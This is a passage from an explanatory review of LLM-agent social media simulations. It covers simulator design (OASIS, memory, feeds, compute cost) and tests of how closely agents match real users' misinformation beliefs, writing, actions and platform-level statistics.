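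*From Who They Are to How They Act* (La Gatta, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) adds a much smaller record of four counters, which hold the number of steps since the agent last posted, re-shared, reacted to someone else's post, or did nothing. The program turns them into a short text. An agent described as an occasional user needs this information to space out its actions.

Other designs search the agent's past interactions. In *Ahead of the Spread*, a study of early fake-news detection, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) store recent interactions as vectors, lists of numbers that encode meaning, and retrieve the ones closest to the new item. They also store periodic summaries, which they search for the people, events and topics that a language model identifies in each new item. With this design, Marta's agent could recall a post about the hospital from weeks ago, which a five-step window would have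 lost, but each turn would require more model computation.

### What the agent may do

OASIS offers 21 actions, including posting, muting, searching and undoing a like, and researchers choose a subset for each study. In their experiment on how stories spread, Yang and colleagues let agents only like, repost, follow or do nothing, partly because the small model behind the agents could not handle more actions.

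The format of the model's response also affects behaviour. OASIS prompts the model for a reason and then a list of actions, so an agent can like three posts and follow two people in a single turn. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the agent must choose exactly one of posting, reposting, replying or staying silent. Roytburg and Ippolito's agents may open several threads, but the first post or comment ends the turn.

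The program then checks the reply, because models sometimes return broken formatting or refer to a post that does not exist. La Gatta and colleagues repeat the prompt until the answer is valid. Roytburg and Ippolito allow six attempts and then record the turn as exhausted. A researcher who measures how often agents stay silent has to count these failures separately from decisions to do nothing.

Valid actions go into a database. A like raises a count, a comment joins a thread, and a follow adds a link between two accounts. Whether the new link changes what an agent sees depends on the feed rule. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, following an account brings its posts into the half of the feed reserved for followed accounts, so the network and the feed shape each other over 50 steps. Li, Wertz and colleagues' agents can also follow people, but their feeds stay random. Roytburg and Ippolito's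 simulation has no follow action and approximates one by placing posts from an agent's most frequent contacts at the top of its feed.

An agent's stored state may also include its opinions. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* assigns each agent a stance on AI regulation from −2 to 2 and instructs it in the prompt not to change that stance. A simulation with that rule can be used to study who speaks up, but not persuasion.

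### OASIS and the million-agent run

OASIS has five parts that work separately. The environment server is the database of users, posts, links and past actions. A recommendation system fills a table of suggested posts for each user, the time engine selects which agents are active, and the agent module assembles prompts and handles memory. The fifth part, the scalable inferencer, spreads requests to the language model across the available graphics processors (GPUs), and agents can send new requests while earlier ones are still waiting.

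Researchers can replace any part without rebuilding the others. Li, Wertz and colleagues kept the OASIS machinery for running agents and wrote their own feeds, and Roytburg and Ippolito also adapted their platform from OASIS. Two of the three designs in the table are therefore based on OASIS but differ in almost every row, so a reader who knows only that a study used OASIS knows little about what its agents saw.

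In the largest experiment, Yang and colleagues started with 196 real users with large followings, the core users, and had a language model generate a million others. Each generated user drew two topics of interest and followed core users on those topics with a probability that the main text gives as 0.2 and the appendix as 0.1. The activation probability was 0.1 for core users and 0.01 for everyone else. The run covered 60 steps, or three simulated hours, and took up to a week on 24 A100 GPUs.

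The number of turns was far below a million per step:

1,000,000 × 60 × 0.01 + 196 × 60 × 0.1 ≈ 601,000

An ordinary agent would take 0.6 turns on average during the run. The chance that it got none is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so more than half of the million accounts never took a turn. They still served as followers and potential readers, but the experiment is closer to a simulation of 450,000 people who each took one or two turns.

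The time per step also grows unevenly with the number of agents. In one Reddit experiment on four GPUs, a step took 20 seconds with 100 agents, 50 seconds with 1,000 and 15 minutes with 10,000. The hardware probably had spare capacity in the smaller runs and a long queue in the largest.

### Counting the model calls

A researcher can estimate the cost of a design before running it:

calls = agents × steps × activation probability × calls per turn

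Simulating 1,000 agents for one day of 480 three-minute steps takes 4,800 calls if 1% of agents are active at each step and each turn uses one call. A study of manipulation also needs replicates and a matched baseline, the same simulation without the operators. Ten runs with the operators and ten without take 96,000 calls. If every agent acted at every step, the same study would take 9.6 million.

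By this formula, Li, Wertz and colleagues made 15,000 × 20 = 300,000 calls, half as many as the million-agent run, with only 1.5% as many agents. Their prompts were also much longer. Over 20 steps, each agent received 20 new feeds, and the five-step memory window repeated earlier feeds 85 times. At 40 posts per feed, those 105 feeds contained 4,200 posts per agent, or 63 million in all. Without memory, the total would have been 12 million.

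Running time also depends on the model's size and the software that serves it. Orlando and colleagues needed about an hour per step for only 50 agents because they ran a 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. At that pace, a 50-step run takes 50 hours, and their nine runs take 450 hours, or almost 19 days if run one after another. Roytburg and Ippolito used roughly 3,500 GPU-hours for their 214 runs. These computing demands help explain why many studies have small populations and few replicates.

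Hybrid designs cut the bill by giving a language model to only a few agents. *GASim* (2026) describes the usual pattern, which an earlier simulator called HiSim introduced: language models run the opinion leaders, and the rest of the population follows numerical rules. A typical rule is bounded confidence. Each agent's opinion is a number x, and when agent i meets agent j,

x_i becomes x_i + μ(x_j − x_i), but only if |x_j − x_i| < ε

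so people move a fraction μ towards those who already roughly agree with them and ignore everybody else.

Model-driven and rule-based agents have to influence each other. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), each of a few hundred model-driven users has a rule-based "mirror". At each step the program scores the stance and intensity of the user's latest message and gives the result to the mirror, whose neighbours then react to it. The amount of model computation should depend only on the number of model-driven users. *GASim* reassigns agents between the two kinds during the run, since an ordinary account can become influential halfway through. Its program picks the model-driven agents by how varied the opinions around them are. AgentTorch, a simulator that Yang and colleagues compare with their own, handles 8.4 million agents by having a model answer once for each type of person, such as an age and gender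 group.

For research on misinformation, hybrid simulations lose a lot because most of the audience doesn't read the posts. If the wording of posts matters, a low activation probability is a better way to save compute, because every agent that acts still reads them.

### How much the choice of model matters

Roytburg and Ippolito tested whether an agent's success on a network depends on its persona or on the language model behind it. They used five open models from different companies, each with 20 to 32 billion parameters, and mixed two, three or four of them in a network. They rotated the models across the personas, so that the same persona ran on different models in different runs. They measured success by the number of comments an agent received per post.

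| Models in the network | Variation explained by the model | Variation explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

When they repeated the calculation on data held back from the fit, the model's share in the four-way networks stayed at 32%. The persona's share fell to −7%, meaning that predictions based on the persona were worse than guessing the average.

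OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b drew the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it. Mistral's Magistral Small was unpopular with all agents, including those running on the same model. A persona running on Magistral received 8.9 comments per post, against 11.5 for the same persona on gpt-oss-20b. The difference seems to come from the writing. A simple classifier identified which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time, but identified the right persona out of 43 only 33% of the time. That is still 14 times better than chance, so the personas did affect the text.

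The models also differed in how much they posted. The team capped each model's share of posts because, without the cap, GLM-4 wrote 74% to 83% of everything in the network.

The study is a limited guide to simulated people. Its personas describe AI agents, and language models probably wrote most of the posts in them, so the personas may differ from each other less than human ones would. The outcome it measures is the attention agents received, which is only one part of behaviour. The four-model result comes from 24 runs with two random seeds. Most of the variation in comments was unrelated to the model or the persona.

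Even so, the finding matters for any simulation that mixes models. If operators ran on gpt-oss-20b and ordinary users on Magistral, the operators might win more comments without any skill at manipulation. Orlando and colleagues avoid this problem by running every agent on one model, though they acknowledge that their results then inherit that model's habits. Because those habits affect every agent, comparing agents with each other cannot reveal them.

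### Too many talkers

Most people on social media read far more than they write. In 2021, before Twitter was sold and renamed, the Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adults on the platform wrote 97% of all tweets by American adults. Simulated users tend to do the opposite. La Gatta and colleagues report that agents given only a biography and interests drift towards writing posts and away from re-sharing, commenting and doing nothing, whoever they are supposed to represent.

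Other studies fit this pattern. Roytburg and Ippolito's agents had about 30 turns each and wrote about 25 comments on other agents' posts plus a few posts of their own, since they were prompted to make one contribution per turn and had no way to decline. In the million-agent OASIS run, where the list of actions did not include doing nothing, roughly 601,000 turns produced 733,824 posts, more than one per turn.

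This is probably partly because developers train language models to respond to whatever they receive. Prompts such as "engage with those you find relevant or interesting" further encourage agents to respond. To counter this, OASIS's full action list describes "do nothing" as what the user wants most of the time.

A low activation probability makes a population quieter, but it does not create silent readers, because an inactive agent never receives a feed. A silent reader sees the hospital rumour, may believe it, and scrolls on. A study that measures exposure or belief has to distinguish the two, so it helps to have an explicit action for reading without reacting, like the "view" option that Gu and colleagues provide.

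La Gatta and colleagues instead write participation habits into the persona. They define seven styles, including Silent Observers, who post only under strong provocation, Content Amplifiers, who mostly re-share, and Proactive Contributors, who mostly write. In simulations with 980 agents, participation stayed varied with these descriptions but not with identity alone. The styles only describe tendencies, and the rest of the prompt also affects what the model does, so a Silent Observer can still speak up. This is realistic, but it means that the amount of silence depends partly on the model, and researchers have to count afterwards how often agents stayed silent.

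Li, Wertz and colleagues dropped every agent that took no action in any of the 20 steps, which reduced the population from 15,000 to 13,835. The remaining agents acted in about 99% of their steps. The agents were therefore either almost always active or never active, unlike a person who likes a post every few days.

The exclusions also affected the five groups in the experiment unevenly. The control group, which saw an unmodified feed, kept 2,447 agents, while each of the other four kept between 2,827 and 2,878. If each group started with about 3,000 agents, the control group lost about 18% and the others 4% to 6%, a difference far too large to be due to random assignment. Agents that never act engage with no news, so excluding them makes the control group look more engaged than it was. The study therefore probably understates the effect of the changed feeds. Counting every agent would avoid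 this uncertainty.

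## Comparing single agents with the people they stand for

Only a comparison with people can show whether the habits agents get from their language model are human. In the closest comparison, researchers put one agent in the position of one real person and measure how well its answers, posts or actions match that person's. A good match does not guarantee that a thousand such agents will behave like the users of a real platform, but a poor match is a reason to distrust what they do together.

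### How to test an agent against a person

Researchers can compare an agent with the person it stands for by using the method Park and colleagues used to compare kinds of persona. The model sees part of what a person told the researchers and has to supply the rest in character. Suppose Marta and 99 other people have rated the claim that their local hospital is about to close, from 1 (inaccurate) to 7 (accurate). Each person's agent then rates the same claim.

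Comparing the two distributions of ratings shows whether as many agents as people chose each rating. Correlating each agent's rating with its human counterpart's shows whether agents tend to believe the claim when the people they stand for do. The researcher can also check what predicts the ratings, for instance whether trust in doctors matters as much among agents as among people. A simulation can pass one of these checks and fail the others. If a program randomly assigned each of the 100 human ratings to a different agent, the distributions would match perfectly, but the agents' ratings would generally be unrelated to those of their own counterparts.

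### Three surveys about false claims

Choi and colleagues made all of these comparisons for misinformation, using three online surveys in which people had rated false claims.

| Survey | People | Country and year | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 486 | United States, 2023 | 5, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals |
| Climate change | 377 | United States, 2025 | 3, such as that one eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than humanity does |
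| Pandemic politics | 708 | South Korea, 2020 | 5, such as that hospitals ran short of masks because the government sent them to China |

Every participant had said whether they believed each claim and whether they would share it. The surveys also recorded demographics, attitudes and habits such as trust in science and social media use, and personal networks. Participants named people they talked to regularly and, depending on the survey, described each person's age, politics or closeness to the participant, and said how many of them knew one another.

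The team turned each record into a profile and prompted a model to answer as that person, using only the profile and giving a single number. The prompt asked for a best estimate when the profile lacked the relevant information and did not allow "unknown" as an answer. They asked about belief and sharing in separate prompts. The team tested thirteen model set-ups, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the open model Olmo 3.1, some of which wrote out their reasoning before answering.

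The agents roughly reproduced the spread of answers but were poor at matching individuals. The team measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which puts people in order by their answers and compares the two orders. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of people and d is the gap between a person's place in one list and in the other. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. When the team averaged the answers of all thirteen set-ups, the agents' beliefs correlated with those of their own counterparts at .244 for health, .293 for climate and .316 for politics. For sharing the figures were .279, .154 and .020. Choi and colleagues call the agreement moderate in most settings, but .020 means that the agents' answers held practically no information about which Koreans would share a claim.

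In the Korean survey, agents could also match the overall distribution of answers without predicting individual people's answers. In one version of the test, shifting the answers of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast by an average of 1.8% of the scale's length would have made its distribution of sharing identical to the human one, but the correlation between its answers and those of the people it simulated was −.003. Most participants had refused to share the claims, so agents that nearly always refused matched the totals without identifying the few people who would have shared them.

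### Belief and sharing in near lockstep

The agents' answers were also much more orderly than people's. The table shows the results for the original prompt.

| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of belief with sharing, people | .606 | .418 | .342 |
| Correlation of belief with sharing, agents | .925 | .956 | .749 |
| Variance in belief that the profile explains, people | 6.9% | 10.2% | 22.8% |
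| Variance in belief that the profile explains, agents | 83.1% | 75.9% | 74.0% |
| Variance in sharing that the profile explains, people | 19.1% | 20.5% | 4.2% |
| Variance in sharing that the profile explains, agents | 86.2% | 75.2% | 58.0% |

Among people, belief in the health claims and willingness to share them had a correlation of .606, so those who believed the claims tended to be more willing to share them, with many exceptions. Among the agents the correlation was .925, so ranking them by belief gives almost the same order as ranking them by willingness to share. The model had no access to its answer about belief when it answered about sharing, but it derived both from the same profile, evidently in much the same way.

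The lower rows use R², the share of the variation in the answers that a statistical model can predict from the profile:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

The share of variance explained is 0 when predictions are no better than guessing the average for everybody, and 1 when they are perfect. Choi and colleagues fitted a regression to four fifths of the respondents, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been used as the test. In people, the profile explained between 4% and 23% of the variance. The rest comes from everything a questionnaire leaves out, such as an article someone read last week, a bad mood or a careless click.

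In agents, the profile explained between 58% and 87% of the variation across the three prompt versions the team tried. The method almost guarantees a high figure, because little besides the profile and randomness in the model's output could make two agents differ. A researcher who used simulated answers to find out who falls for false claims would see clear patterns and be far too confident in them.

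Averaging probably widened the gap. Before calculating these figures, the team averaged all the models' answers for each respondent, which cancels much of the randomness in any one model, while each human answered only once. A single agent on a single model would probably look somewhat less orderly, though averaging is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

### What this does to a simulated rumour

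On a real platform, some of the people who repost the hospital story believe it. Others repost it to mock it, to ask whether it is true, or to entertain their friends. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate.

If agents share only what they believe, a story can't pass through a group of sceptics, whereas a real sceptic's sarcastic repost could carry it to believers beyond that group. The simulation would therefore confine the story to the groups most inclined to accept it. But agents that believe a story also share it more reliably than people do, so the simulation could underestimate or overestimate the total spread, depending on the size of those groups.

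Suppose a fact-check lowers belief by one standard deviation among both agents and people. If belief drives sharing as strongly as the climate correlations suggest, sharing would fall by about 0.96 standard deviations among agents and 0.42 among people. This estimate is rough because it treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one and assumes that the whole link is causal, but it suggests that a simulation could more than double the apparent benefit of a fact-check.

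### Friends who hardly count

Choi and colleagues then asked which parts of the profile did the predicting. They removed one block of information at a time from the regression and calculated the loss:

importance of a block = 1 − (R² without the block / R² with everything)

In all three surveys, both attitudes and personal networks mattered for people's answers, while agents' answers depended mostly on attitudes and habits. Removing the network from the agents' profiles made little or no difference. Two agents with the same attitudes would answer much alike even if one profile listed five liberal friends and the other five conservative ones.

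The agents most overweighted trust in science, political leaning and social media use, which are common topics in misinformation research. The team analysed more than 42,000 pieces of the models' written reasoning and found that they often mentioned these factors and seldom mentioned the network. It also searched Olmo's public training text and found passages that repeatedly linked the same factors to misinformation. The models may be reproducing the usual account of who believes false claims, although the team presents this evidence as suggestive rather than as proof of a cause.

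Changing the layout of the prompt did not help, and the network stayed unimportant in every version. The original prompt put the network at the top of the profile. Moving it to the end slightly raised all three correlations between belief and sharing, to .930, .957 and .773. Replacing the detailed answers with summary scores, such as the number of contacts and the share who knew one another, gave correlations of .898, .953 and .742. Summary scores lowered the variance explained in health beliefs from 83% to 69%, but that is still ten times the human figure.

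These friends appeared only in the profile text. An agent that sees its contacts' posts in a feed may well respond to them, so the finding applies most directly to simulations that rely on a description of the person's social circle in the persona to influence the agent.

### Adding beliefs to the profile

If the models rely so heavily on attitudes, better information about attitudes might improve their predictions. *BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two sets of American data in which people had judged whether claims were true. One covered 409 people who each judged the same 100 claims, and the other covered 318 people who each judged three rumours.

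Seven models predicted each judgement. With no information about the person, they were right 88.9% of the time on the 100 claims and 56.8% on the rumours. A model can reach the first figure by judging the claims itself if most people find them easy to classify. The figure is therefore little evidence of fidelity to a particular person, and reporting only the final accuracy would hide this.

Adding a person's demographics to the prompt lowered accuracy on both datasets, while adding beliefs raised it. The most useful beliefs came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Borah and colleagues looked up the most common answers among people of the same age group, gender, education or area and added them to the prompt. Together with demographics, these answers brought accuracy to 90.9% on the claims and 65.6% on the rumours. Adding two other judgements by the same participant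 helped less. The reported gains are somewhat inflated because the team tried seven categories of belief and reported the result for the best one.

The team then checked whether the models were relying on stereotypes. It swapped one demographic label, such as "rural" for "urban", kept the claim the same and counted how often the prediction changed. It included claims that the two groups had answered alike, so any change there was unjustified. Llama and DeepSeek models changed their predictions often, especially when the label for education or living area was swapped, while Mistral and Qwen models changed theirs less often.

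Training helped more than prompting. Borah and colleagues first trained a small add-on to predict how demographic groups answer the World Values Survey. They then froze it and trained a second component to predict the participant's judgement from its output and the claim. On a further study with different participants, Qwen reached 92.4% accuracy with this two-stage training, compared with 72.0% with ordinary one-stage training. Swapping demographic labels changed almost none of the two-stage model's predictions. The team notes that the further study used a standardised set of claims selected for reliability, which may have made it an easier test. On the original data, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 76.0% to 79.2%.

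### Writing like a particular person

An agent that answers a survey well may still write unlike any real user of the platform. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, had a small open model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, imitate X users who wrote about politics in English or German in early 2023. For politicians, the model was given a name, a party and a topic and wrote a post. For ordinary users, it was given earlier posts with the user's replies and replied to a new post.

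The team compared the generated replies with what the person actually wrote. BLEU, a score from 0 to 1, measures how many short sequences of words the two texts have in common. The length ratio is the length of the generated text divided by that of the real one, so 1 is ideal. With prompting alone, BLEU was .019 for English replies and .005 for German ones, and the German replies were almost twice as long as the originals.

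Low overlap is expected, because nobody could predict the exact words of a stranger's reply. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) calls the task conditioned comment prediction and adds a measure of meaning to the count of shared words. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the distance between two vectors ranges from 0, the closest match, to 2.

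Schwager and colleagues tested three open models with eight billion parameters on X posts in English and German and on comments from a Luxembourgish news site. For each language, the models had to predict the last reply of each of 650 people. The models received up to 29 of the person's earlier replies with the posts they answered, a biography that a larger model wrote from those replies, or both. Control prompts contained no information about the person. The team ran every test on the original models and again after fine-tuning them (training them further) on examples of the task from 3,800 other users per language.

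| Information about the person (Llama 3.1, English) | Distance from the real reply, prompting only | Distance, fine-tuned | Length ratio, prompting only | Length ratio, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .615 | .418 | 4.42 | 1.00 |
| Biography | .513 | .407 | 4.91 | 0.94 |
| Past replies | .428 | .399 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Both | .420 | .397 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

With prompting alone, a biography gave the model some information about the person's opinions, but the replies were almost five times too long. Past replies corrected the length and brought the meaning closer to that of the person's real replies. The output settled after about five past replies. This is a strong reason to use real posts, when they are available, instead of a prose description of the user. The researchers suggest that a model could learn the format even from a stranger's posts.

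In the fine-tuned column, a model given no information about the person had a distance of .418, slightly better than the .420 of an untuned model given the person's biography and history. Giving the fine-tuned model everything reduced the distance only to .397. About nine tenths of the total improvement from .615 therefore came without any information about the individual. The model mostly learned how people reply on X in general and learned only a little about how this person replies.

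Averages also hide odd failures. One user had answered a complaint about a pointless meeting with "Story of my life". The fine-tuned model wrote "You should be grateful you have a job", while the original model wrote the similarly sympathetic "That is annoying".

### How far fine-tuning goes

Fine-tuning worked best in English. In the study of politicians and their followers, it raised BLEU for English replies from .019 to .239 and changed their length from 1.32 to 0.92 times that of real replies. The correlation between the sentiment of generated and real replies rose from .386 to .586. German replies improved much less, with BLEU reaching only .021, and went from too long to too short, at 0.79 times the real length. Schwager and colleagues tested on users who did not appear in the training data, and English BLEU rose from .053 to .083. The two teams chose users and calculated scores differently,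 so their figures are not directly comparable, but both found that results in one language do not carry over to another.

In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning improved the form of the replies but moved them further from real users' replies in meaning. Mistral's Ministral wrote comments almost three times too long before fine-tuning and close to normal length afterward. But the distance in meaning grew for all three models, from .579 to .605 for Llama. A researcher who checked only length and vocabulary would have concluded that the agents had become more realistic. Larger models might avoid this problem, but Schwager and colleagues did not test that possibility.

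Such tests also raise a question of consent. Münker and colleagues used public posts by people who had not agreed to be imitated by a model. They withheld the dataset and the fitted models to protect the posters, so other teams cannot repeat the test on the same people.

### Classifiers that recognise the agents

Researchers can also test whether agents' writing in general passes for human, instead of comparing an agent's reply with one real reply. Many studies have shown people text and asked whether it sounded real. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a real Reddit conversation beside one generated by language models. Generated discussions can pass such tests, but people are easy to fool because they look for a plausible comment and miss patterns that appear only across thousands of comments.

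In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories, to tell AI replies from human ones. They had nine open models reply to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit, and mixed the results with an equal number of human replies. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

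When the prompt contained a persona description, the usual method in simulations, accuracy never fell below 85%. The description itself made almost no difference compared with a bare request for a reply, and for some models it made the text slightly easier to detect. Pagan and colleagues then added further help step by step:

- Ten of the user's own replies, as examples of style, reduced accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
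- Relevant earlier posts by the same user reduced it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Fine-tuning on top of both had mixed effects. It helped some models that companies had trained to follow instructions, and often made the plain versions easier to detect.

The last result seems to conflict with the gains from fine-tuning elsewhere because the comparisons differ. Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned models that already had the user's posts in the prompt, and fine-tuning also added little at that point in Schwager and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning improves more on a model that has only three earlier exchanges to learn from. In Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, a classifier sorted replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned. It identified prompted replies most easily and had the most trouble telling fine-tuned replies from human ones. Its overall score was about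 .70 in English and .73 in German, compared with about .33 for random guessing among three equal groups.

Llama with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect as AI than models a tenth of its size. Models without instruction training sounded more human than those with it, probably because the training teaches a regular, helpful style that few people use on Reddit.

Pagan and colleagues also generated 20 candidate replies to each message and tested two ways of picking the best. Picking the one that looked most human to a second classifier reduced detection by a further 5 to 10 points, to about 70% to 80% in the best cases, but those replies were less similar in meaning to the person's real reply. Picking the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply raised the median similarity on X from .19 to .32 (on a scale where 1 is identical), but did not reliably make the text sound more human.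 The two methods chose the same candidate only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. Picking by meaning also requires the real reply, so it can show what a model is capable of but cannot be used in a simulation, where no real reply exists.

Whether agents can be detected matters little if they still respond to posts as people do, but the traits that give them away may affect their responses. Toxicity was among the strongest signs that an account was simulated on all three platforms, and positive and negative emotion remained hard to imitate after every improvement. People spread rumours partly out of anger or fear, so agents that are too polite may react too mildly.

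Richer histories can make agents more toxic than the people they stand for. Nudo and colleagues, whose agents exaggerated their users' partisanship, also measured toxic language. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. Agents that knew only a user's political leaning wrote fewer toxic replies than the real users, but Google's Gemini models wrote more after reading 30 of the user's tweets. Most models' replies were also more toxic than the typical tweet in their prompts, as if the angriest examples had the most influence. DeepSeek's agents used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as people did. Their vocabulary looked varied over a few tweets but grew repetitive over many.

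Agents given a persona without examples tend to be too mild, and those given a persona with examples may be too harsh, so no single correction for tone will suit every agent. The only way to know which error a simulation has is to compare its toxicity with that of real posts from the same users after any change to the prompt.

### Choosing what to do

Much of what social media users do is choose posts and react to them, and survey answers and the wording of posts don't capture this. In *PsyMemBehav*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict these choices and reactions, using records of 5,862 people on Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, with about 950 actions each. The model received a person's profile, five relevant past actions and a discussion thread. It first had to pick the post or comment the person had responded to, then say whether the person had commented,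 liked or reposted.

| Model | Right post or comment | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, before training | 47.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after training | 65.3% | 71.4% |

Whether 66% is a good score depends on how common each action was. If 60% of the records were comments, a program that always answered "comment" would score 60% without using any information about the user. Training still produced a real gain, since a model that had trailed the leading commercial ones overtook them on the same test.

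The training had two stages. In the first, another model wrote a plausible explanation linking a person's real action to their profile and history, and Qwen learned to produce both the explanation and the action. In the second, Qwen learned to prefer the better of two attempts, scored on ten criteria with extra weight on the right action. A smaller version's accuracy on actions was 51.6% before training and 47.3% when it was prompted to reason step by step instead of being trained. Training on the actions without explanations gave 49.2%, training with explanations gave 53.6%, and adding the second stage raised accuracy to 59.5%.

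More history did not always help. Zhang and colleagues got the best results with five past actions chosen for relevance to the thread, and adding more brought in noise. Schwager and colleagues supplied the most recent replies in order and found that word overlap kept improving up to 29 replies. The way the history was selected may explain the difference, since the five most relevant actions probably contain most of the useful evidence and the sixth is less relevant.

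All of this concerns only moments when the person responded. The logs don't include posts that someone saw and ignored, so Zhang and colleagues' test has no "do nothing" option. An agent could score highly and still react to far more posts than the person it simulates, as simulated users typically do.

In their study of English and German users, Münker and colleagues trained a separate classifier, rather than a text-generating model, to predict whether a user would reply to a post. They used equal numbers of replies and non-replies. The classifier scored .97 in English and .70 in German, where 1 is perfect. But the team counted a post as ignored whenever their data contained no reply from that user, although many users had probably never seen the post. The English score may be so high partly because it is easy to tell politicians a user follows from those the user never encounters. A firmer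 test would need records of which posts appeared on each user's screen, which platforms hold but rarely release.

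## Comparing the whole population with a real platform

Tests of single agents don't cover who reads what, how often accounts become active, or when new ones join. To check the whole population, researchers run the simulation and compare a few statistics from its log with the same statistics from a real community's records.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Activity | Posts, comments and active accounts per day, and the share of all posts written by the busiest 1% of accounts |
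| Follower distribution | How many accounts have no followers, one, ten, ten thousand and so on |
| Clustering | For an account with k contacts and e links among those contacts, 2e / (k(k − 1)), averaged over all accounts |
| Toxicity | A classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a text is toxic, averaged over all texts |
| Topics | Which subjects appear in both sets of texts, after a program has grouped each set by meaning |
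| Cascade size | The number of accounts that share a story, including the one that posted it |
| Cascade depth | The longest chain of reshares leading back to the original post |
| Cascade breadth | The largest number of accounts at any one depth |

A cascade is a post together with all its reshares, drawn as a tree. Suppose Marta posts the hospital story, six people reshare it from her, and two more reshare it from one of those six. The cascade has size 9, depth 2 and breadth 6. If the story had passed along a chain of nine people, the size would still be 9, but the depth would be 8 and the breadth 1. Researchers therefore can't tell from size alone whether a post was broadcast to many people at once or passed from friend to friend.

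### Thirty simulated months of a technology forum

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) makes an unusually careful comparison of this kind. It simulates v/technology, the technology forum of Voat, a defunct site that resembled Reddit. Voat suits such a comparison because researchers have data from its launch to its shutdown. The forum was small, with about 576 users in a 30-day period, 32 of them active on a typical day, and roughly one comment per post.

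The team took its settings from ten 30-day windows of real data and kept 30 other windows for the comparison. Its agents ran on Y Social, which imitates a Reddit-like forum, and used Dolphin Mistral 24B, an "uncensored" model. The team chose it because models trained to be polite tend to avoid the quarrels found on such a forum.

Each persona had an age, an education level, two to five technology interests and one of four right-of-centre political outlooks. It also had a toxicity level, which was "absolutely no" for 80% of agents, "no" for 15% and "moderately" for 5%. The team chose these details to be plausible and did not draw them from records of Voat users.

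Each simulation began with 50 agents, and every day new agents joined and those inactive longest left. An active agent could take one to ten actions, and most could take very few. For each action, the program offered three options: doing nothing, and two drawn at random from reading, searching, commenting, sharing a link and posting. Reading was drawn most often. The links came from a pool of 1,000 that real Voat users had posted. All agents saw the same feed, ranked by number of reactions, and posts disappeared from it after 96 hourly rounds. The agents had no memory, and when replying in a thread they saw at most three earlier messages.

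The team ran 30 replicates, each covering 30 simulated days. The table gives the averages and shows whether the 99% confidence intervals of the simulation and the real forum overlap.

| Measure | Simulation | Voat | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Posts that open a thread | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | No |
| Messages per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 | No |
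| Contacts per user | 2.72 | 2.31 | No |
| Clustering | 0.017 | 0.004 | No |
| Toxicity, all texts | 0.143 | 0.119 | No |
| Toxicity, opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 | No |
| Toxicity, comments | 0.161 | 0.189 | No |

The simulation reproduced the forum's size and pace partly because the team had taken the rates of growth and posting from the same forum. Overlapping intervals are also a lenient test. With 30 runs and 30 windows, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so a daily audience 14% too large still counts as a match. The team describes these overlaps as coarse agreement.

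The real months also differed from one another far more than the simulated ones did. The standard deviation of the number of comments was 263 on Voat and 46 in the simulation. The 30 runs are therefore closer to one typical month repeated 30 times than to 30 different months on a real forum, and they include no unusually busy weeks in which a rumour could spread.

The simulation differed most from Voat in how unequally users took part. In a typical window, the busiest 1% of Voat users wrote 30.4% of the opening posts, while the busiest 1% of agents wrote 5.1%. Voat has no follower counts, so the team linked users who had replied to each other. The best-connected 1% held 20.3% of all connections on Voat and 7.2% in the simulation. The upper end of the distribution of connections fitted a power law, in which very well-connected users are rare but not vanishingly rare, in 28 of 30 Voat windows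 but only five of 30 simulations. A study of misinformation in this simulated forum would lack the few prominent accounts that can spread a story across the forum.

Agents also returned to the same partners less often than Voat users did. In the simulation, 5.9% of connected pairs interacted more than once, compared with 8.7% on Voat. The team attributes this partly to the agents' lack of memory, which gives them no reason to seek out an old opponent.

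Some of the network figures depend on which users are counted. The simulated network includes all 610 users, but the Voat network includes only 486 of 591, probably because the others never exchanged a reply. The paper reports that the largest connected group held 66.5% of the simulated network and 85.3% of Voat's. Counting all 591 Voat users lowers Voat's share to about 70%, which removes most of the gap. However, it widens the gap in contacts per user, because Voat's average falls to about 1.9.

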